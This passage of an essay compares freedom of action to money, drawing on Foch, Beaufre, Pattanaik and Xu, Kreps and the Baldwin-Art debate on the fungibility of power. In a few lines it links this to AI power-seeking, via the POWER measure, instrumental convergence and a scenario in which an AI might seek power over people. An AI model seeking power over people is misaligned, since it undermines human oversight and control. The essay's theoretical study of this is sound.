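In the example with three objectives, if the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, blocking the attacker's favourite reduces the attacker's expected gain and the defender's expected loss by 0.25 each. Now suppose that the defender's losses are also evenly spread between 0 and 1 but are unrelated to the attacker's values. With no block, the defender expects to lose 0.5. If he blocks the objective whose loss would hurt him most, his expected loss falls by 0.125, to 0.375, while the attacker's expected gain falls by only about 0.08, from 0.75 to 0.67.

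If the two parties are separate enough, neither has to take anything from the other. *Lower stakes alignment scenario* describes a universe split in two, with an AI system in one half and people in the other. Making the AI behave well in its own half might still be hard, but the AI would have no general reason to seek power over the people. The danger therefore depends on both what the AI wants and how the world is arranged.

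The French advice to keep one's own freedom of action and deny the enemy his contains two aims, which coincide only when the two sides' total freedom is nearly fixed. Otherwise, a side can lose some of its own freedom by restricting the enemy's. Germany's submarine campaign in the First World War severely restricted British shipping but also helped bring the United States into the war against Germany, which Beaufre counted among the reasons Germany lost.

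## Whether the ability to choose can be a general currency of power

Judging whether Germany's submarine campaign benefited it would require a common measure for the British ships it sank and the American divisions it helped bring into the war. Prices provide such a measure for different goods. If freedom of action could do the same for strategy, we could add up what each side has before knowing what anyone wants, and the ability to choose would be a currency of power.

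People use money mainly as a unit of account, in which they state the value of other things; a medium of exchange, which they accept because they can pass it on; and a store of value, which lets them sell something today and buy something else next year. Freedom of action can do some of what money does, but much less than comparing it to a currency suggests.

### Counting options

Using the ability to choose as a unit of account requires a rule for deciding which of two sets of options offers more freedom. Economists usually start with a finite list of possible options, as Ryan (2012) does in *Freedom*. They form every possible set from the list, then look for reasonable conditions for ranking the sets.

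Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three such conditions, or axioms:

1. All sets with only one option offer the same freedom. A commander who can go only to Metz is no freer than one who can go only to Bitche.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

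They proved that only one consistent ranking satisfies all three. If $|A|$ is the number of options in set $A$, then

$$A \text{ offers at least as much freedom as } B \iff |A| \ge |B|$$

Four towns, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, are enough to illustrate the proof. By the first axiom, $\{a\}$ and $\{c\}$ rank equally, so adding $b$ to both makes $\{a,b\}$ rank equally with $\{b,c\}$. In the same way, $\{b\}$ and $\{d\}$ rank equally, so adding $c$ to both makes $\{b,c\}$ rank equally with $\{c,d\}$. Therefore $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ rank equally, although they have no town in common. By the second axiom, $\{a,b\}$ ranks above $\{a\}$, so adding $c$ to both puts $\{a,b,c\}$ above $\{a,c\}$. Repeating these steps gives the result for sets of any size.

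Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the counting rule "naive", although it would provide a very convenient unit of account. Suppose two farm tracks, one to the north and one to the south, lead to the same bridge, and there is a ford ten miles away. By the first axiom, having only the north track is as good as having only the ford. By the third, having both tracks is then as good as having the ford and the south track. An officer would prefer the ford and the south track, because an enemy battalion on the bridge would close both tracks at once.

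A numerical example shows the error caused by ignoring near-duplicates. Suppose each option has a value between 0 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely, and the commander chooses the best option once he knows the values.

| Options | Number | Expected value of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Three with independent values | 3 | 0.75 |
| Two identical, one independent | 3 | 0.67 |
| Three identical | 3 | 0.50 |
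| Two with independent values | 2 | 0.67 |

The value of $k$ independent options is $k/(k+1)$, as in the simplest POWER calculation. Counting ranks three identical options above two independent ones, although the two independent ones are worth a third more. Many real options fall between identical and independent. If three options are identical with probability $r$ and independent otherwise, the best of them is worth $0.75 - 0.25r$ on average. When $r$ is above one third, a commander would do better with two options he knew to be independent.

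Choice can have intrinsic as well as instrumental value, a distinction Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) discusses in *Freedom of choice*. Someone may well care about having chosen his own career even if he would have ended up in the same job anyway. Pattanaik and Xu could reply that they were ranking freedom itself, not what people can get by using it. That reply does not help here, because the French strategists wanted freedom of action for what an army or a state could do with it.

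Klemisch-Ahlert compares counting with a ranking based on the range that the options cover, then looks for ways to combine them. Ranking by range works well for the farm tracks, since two tracks to one bridge cover hardly more than one. But it requires a measure of how different two options are, which depends on what somebody wants to do. Foch's 18-mile and 24-mile roads to Bitche are nearly the same option for an officer choosing a destination, but the difference between them may be all that matters to one trying to keep his wagons away from a German division. The same problem arose in Thorstad's Dreamland, where the result depended on whether one kind of sheep-counting differs from another.

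Soldiers have a further reason to be wary of these rankings. Ryan notes that they take the list of available options as given and so ignore "negative freedoms", meaning freedom from interference by other people. Foch's officers spent most of their effort finding out which roads the enemy would leave open, and they could have applied such a ranking reliably only after that work was done.

### Not knowing what one will want

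Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, valued sets of options so that duplicates add no value. A decision-maker chooses a set now and picks one option from it later. If he already knew what he would want, a set would be worth as much as its best option, so combining two sets would be worth no more than the better one. Kreps allowed the combination to be worth more than either set, because someone unsure of what he will want has a reason to keep both possibilities open.

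Besides ordinary consistency, Kreps's theorem has two conditions. Adding options never makes a set worse. And if adding some options to a set brings no benefit, adding them to a larger set that contains it brings none either. A second track to the bridge is worth nothing to someone who already has the first, and it is still worth nothing after he acquires a ford. Kreps proved that anyone whose preferences meet these conditions behaves as if he had a list of possible future tastes and valued a set $M$ by the formula

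$$V(M) = \sum_{s} \mu(s)\, \max_{x \in M} u_s(x)$$

Here $s$ is a possible taste, $\mu(s)$ is its weight, and $u_s(x)$ is what option $x$ is worth to someone with that taste. The formula takes the value of the best option in the set for each taste, then computes the weighted average of those values.

Suppose a general is waiting for an order either to cut a railway or to take a port. Marching north is worth 10 if the order is to cut the railway and 2 if it is to take the port. Marching south is worth 4 and 8, respectively.

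| Chance that the order names the railway | North only | South only | Both open | Gain over the better single road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

The roads are the same in every row, but the gain from having both open falls from 3 to 0 as the general becomes sure of his task. This explains why freedom is valuable more exactly than any of the French strategists did. It also explains why Foch thought an officer with a clear order should give up options that a commander-in-chief should keep.

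POWER has the same basic form, an average over goals of the best that an agent can do. Turner and colleagues have to choose the goals and their weights, whereas Kreps works backwards from a person's choices. Those choices do not give enough information to remove the arbitrary part. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that models of this kind cannot separate a person's tastes from his beliefs about which taste he will have. In the first row of the table, one could halve the chance of the railway order to 0.25 and double everything the railway is worth, then raise the chance of the port order to 0.75 and cut everything the port is worth by a third. Every number in the row would stay the same. An observer who saw the general give something up to keep both roads open could not tell whether he thought the railway order likely or thought it unlikely but very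 important.

Others have narrowed this gap. Sadowski lets choices depend on outside information, so that they can reveal changes in a person's beliefs. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, let people choose among a richer collection of sets and show that the list of possible future tastes is then essentially unique, which Kreps could not show. They also allow for people who sometimes prefer fewer options. For example, a commander who expects to lose his nerve may want somebody to destroy the bridge behind him, because the option to retreat has negative value for him.

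These improvements help an observer work out one person's values, but they don't give two people a common unit. A general who expects to fight in the mountains and one who expects to fight at sea will put different values on the same pass, and both may be consistent. Which of the two commanders with three roads was freer also depended on the weight given to each possible aim.

### From one field to another

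Even without an exact unit, freedom of action might work as a medium of exchange if a side could easily turn one kind of strength into another. Some political scientists of the 1960s thought power worked this way. Karl Deutsch wrote that "power can be thought of as the currency of politics", and the sociologist Talcott Parsons built much of his political theory on the comparison. David Baldwin criticized the comparison in detail in *Money and Power* (1971).

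Baldwin objected first that power is a relation between people, whereas money is a thing one can own. The counterpart of political power is purchasing power, the ability to get somebody to sell. Money provides this ability, but looking trustworthy or having goods to barter may sometimes work almost as well. By the same reasoning, freedom of action is more like purchasing power than like money.

Freedom of action, unlike a coin, does not have the same value for both parties to an exchange. A government that lets an ally's army cross one of its provinces may lose almost nothing, while the ally gains a route that decides its campaign. The ally has received a right of passage, and nobody could say how much freedom that right is worth.

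Baldwin also argued that a medium of exchange needs a standard of value first. If an economy had 500,000 goods and no money, each good would have 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other good. People avoid this by agreeing to state all values in terms of one good, which then lets them pay with that good or something measured in it. Politics has no such agreement. Soldiers and votes are as easy to count as dollars, but nobody knows how many votes equal a tank. Baldwin concluded that politics is closer to barter. The settlement of the Cuban crisis, which traded missiles for missiles, fits his description well.

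Baldwin developed the practical side of the argument in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). The owner of a nuclear deterrent cannot exchange it for the leadership of the Third World in the way that the owner of an oil field can sell the field and build a factory. When North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, in January 1968, planes loaded with nuclear bombs were no use for rescuing it at short notice, although they could help deter an attack on the United States. Some assets even become liabilities. In Baldwin's example, a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be sure to lose.

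Political scientists call the ease with which a resource can move from one use to another its fungibility. Baldwin used the low fungibility of power resources to explain why strong states so often fail to get their way. In his account, their resources were suited to a different contest, like a good bridge hand in a game of poker. The more usual explanation is that these states lacked skill or will.

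Later American experience gives his argument some support. Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy the limits of military force* (2025) asks why the United States was almost constantly at war after the Soviet collapse yet so often failed against much weaker opponents. It blames overconfidence about turning military means into political results. Defense Priorities is a think tank that argues for a more restrained foreign policy, so its answer is unsurprising, but the record of failures is hard to dispute. It is less clear that the failures are evidence about fungibility in particular, because a state that wants something nobody can supply will fail however easily it can convert its resources.

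Robert Art, the best-known defender of the opposite view, argued in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996) that military power affects other fields in two ways. It can spill over, as when American protection made allied governments more willing to open their economies to one another. A government can also link issues on purpose, asking for an economic concession in return for military help.

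Such links exist. In 1967, when the United States was considering withdrawing troops from West Germany, the West German central bank promised not to exchange its dollars for American gold. In effect, the United States had used its soldiers to support its currency. American troops in Germany also protected France, yet France had been exchanging dollars for gold since 1965. The troops gave the United States very little leverage over France compared with West Germany. Baldwin's theory predicts this difference, since he held that one has to specify whom a resource can influence and on what issues.

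According to Baldwin, Art also suggested that power becomes more fungible the more of it a state has. In *Power and International Relations*, Baldwin replies that this confuses a resource's usefulness with its quantity. Rich people can buy more than poor people, but their dollars are no more fungible. Baldwin writes that either Art's claim is confused or nobody has yet explained its logic. He cites *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), his contribution to an exchange with Art, who answered in the same issue with *Force and fungibility reconsidered*.

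An example supplies at least part of the missing logic. If a state needs five divisions to defend its own territory, then with six it has one to spare for bargaining or for helping an ally, and with ten it has five. Enlarging the army by two thirds makes the part it can use freely five times as large. A division in the larger army is no more versatile than one in the smaller, so Baldwin is right about the word. But Art seems right that very strong states can turn military power to other purposes much more easily than weak ones, which Foch would have recognised as a matter of economy of force.

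Exchanging one resource for another works best within a single operation. In Foch's exercise on the road to Bitche, the flank guard traded ground for time, and an officer could even estimate how much time a given amount of ground would gain. Time served as a local currency because everyone in the corps was working for the same result. If the flank guard's orders had been to hold the village whatever the losses, the extra time would have been of no use to it.

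Conversion between fields is more irregular. At Suez, financial pressure helped to stop the British army, which had no way to relieve the pressure on the pound. Anyone who treats the ability to choose as a general currency has to explain why so many exchanges work in only one direction.

### Spending and saving

Foch warned that economy of force is the art of spending forces well, not of saving them. His advice suggests that freedom of action is a poor store of value, because a general who saves his options for later may lose the chance to use them. Lespart's division, for example, was almost intact when it arrived too late for MacMahon's battle.

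Options are expensive to keep. Soldiers eat whether or not they fight, and as Beaufre complained of nuclear weapons, equipment goes out of date. Options also expire, often because the enemy closes them. Suppose a commander can seize one of three objectives and will learn tomorrow how much each is worth. If he commits himself today he has to choose blindly, and he expects 0.5. If he waits he can choose the best of the three, which is worth 0.75 on average. But the three may all be closed by morning. If $s$ is the probability that they are still open and $c$ is the cost of keeping the army ready for another day, waiting is better only when

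$$0.75\,s - c > 0.5$$

With no upkeep, he should wait if the chance that the objectives stay open is above two thirds. If upkeep for the extra day reduces the value of waiting by 0.1, the chance has to be above 0.8. If it reduces that value by 0.25 or more, he should never wait. A saver who keeps banknotes in a drawer rarely has to make this calculation, although high inflation can force him to.

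Deterrence does not fit the comparison with money well. A buyer gives up money by spending it, whereas a government that uses nuclear weapons to deter succeeds when it does not fire them, so it still has them afterwards. A reputation for carrying out threats also keeps its value when used, and may even grow when other governments give way to it. Both assets still need constant upkeep.

Banking is a better parallel. Baldwin discusses Parsons's idea that political leaders can create power as banks create money, by lending out support that others have deposited with them. If banks keep 20 per cent of deposits in reserve, a first deposit of $10 million can lead to $40 million in loans, provided that the borrowers put the money back into the banks. The banks then hold $50 million in deposits and could not repay everyone on the same day. Governments can similarly promise the same divisions to several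 allies. The French First Army could serve both the president and NATO only as long as they did not need it at the same time. Adding up the options that each promise creates would therefore count more options than anyone could use.

Economists say people hold cash to meet everyday needs, to be ready for opportunities and to guard against the unexpected. Baldwin suggested looking for political counterparts to these motives. There are also military ones, since an army keeps patrols for daily needs, a main body for the decisive blow and a reserve for surprises. In this respect keeping options open is quite like holding money, but a saver can usually choose when to spend, while an enemy may decide when a general has to commit his forces.

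### What is left of the currency view

The best argument for the currency view is that it explains why agents with different aims benefit from the same assets. Foch's column commander, Beaufre's guerrillas, Poirier's president and Russell's coffee-fetching robot have no aim in common, yet all of them benefit from time, information, supplies and a way out of trouble. If each asset mattered for a separate reason, this overlap would be a strange coincidence. The currency view, like instrumental convergence, explains it by the fact that each asset lets its owner do more things.

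Defenders can also point out that money is not perfectly general. Baldwin accepts that being money is a matter of degree. Most people cannot buy an atomic bomb or certain kinds of friendship at any price, and an American quarter does not work in a French vending machine. Since money is still money despite these limits, it would be unfair to reject a currency of power merely for having limits too.

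This is a good argument, but for a weaker claim than its defenders may want. If certain assets are useful for many aims, that is enough to explain why people with different aims collect them, even if the assets can't be added up. Baldwin rejects the comparison with money but still thinks political resources could be roughly ranked by fungibility. He expects money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises to rank near the top, and hula hoops near the bottom. Such a ranking explains why people collect the same assets just as well as a currency would.

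A common measure is also possible among people who share an aim, or who at least agree on the possible aims and how likely each one is. Kreps's formula then gives every additional road or division a value that they can compare with its cost. A headquarters planning a campaign may be roughly in this position, and so may a cabinet deciding which forces to buy. When one side can do everything that another can and more, people can rank the two without agreeing on how to weight the aims.

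The measure does not work for comparing opposing sides. People with very different tastes pay the same price for bread because buying and selling in a market sets that price. Enemies have no market that could set prices for crossroads or alliances, and they have good reason to hide how much they want each one. An analyst who says that one state has 20 per cent more freedom of action than another has therefore chosen himself how much weight to give each option.

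The weaker claim still has a practical use. A state that trains mountain troops and builds railways towards one frontier reveals a good deal about its plans. A state that accumulates gold, fuel and intelligence is also preparing to act, but its neighbours learn very little about what it will do because these assets are useful for so many purposes.
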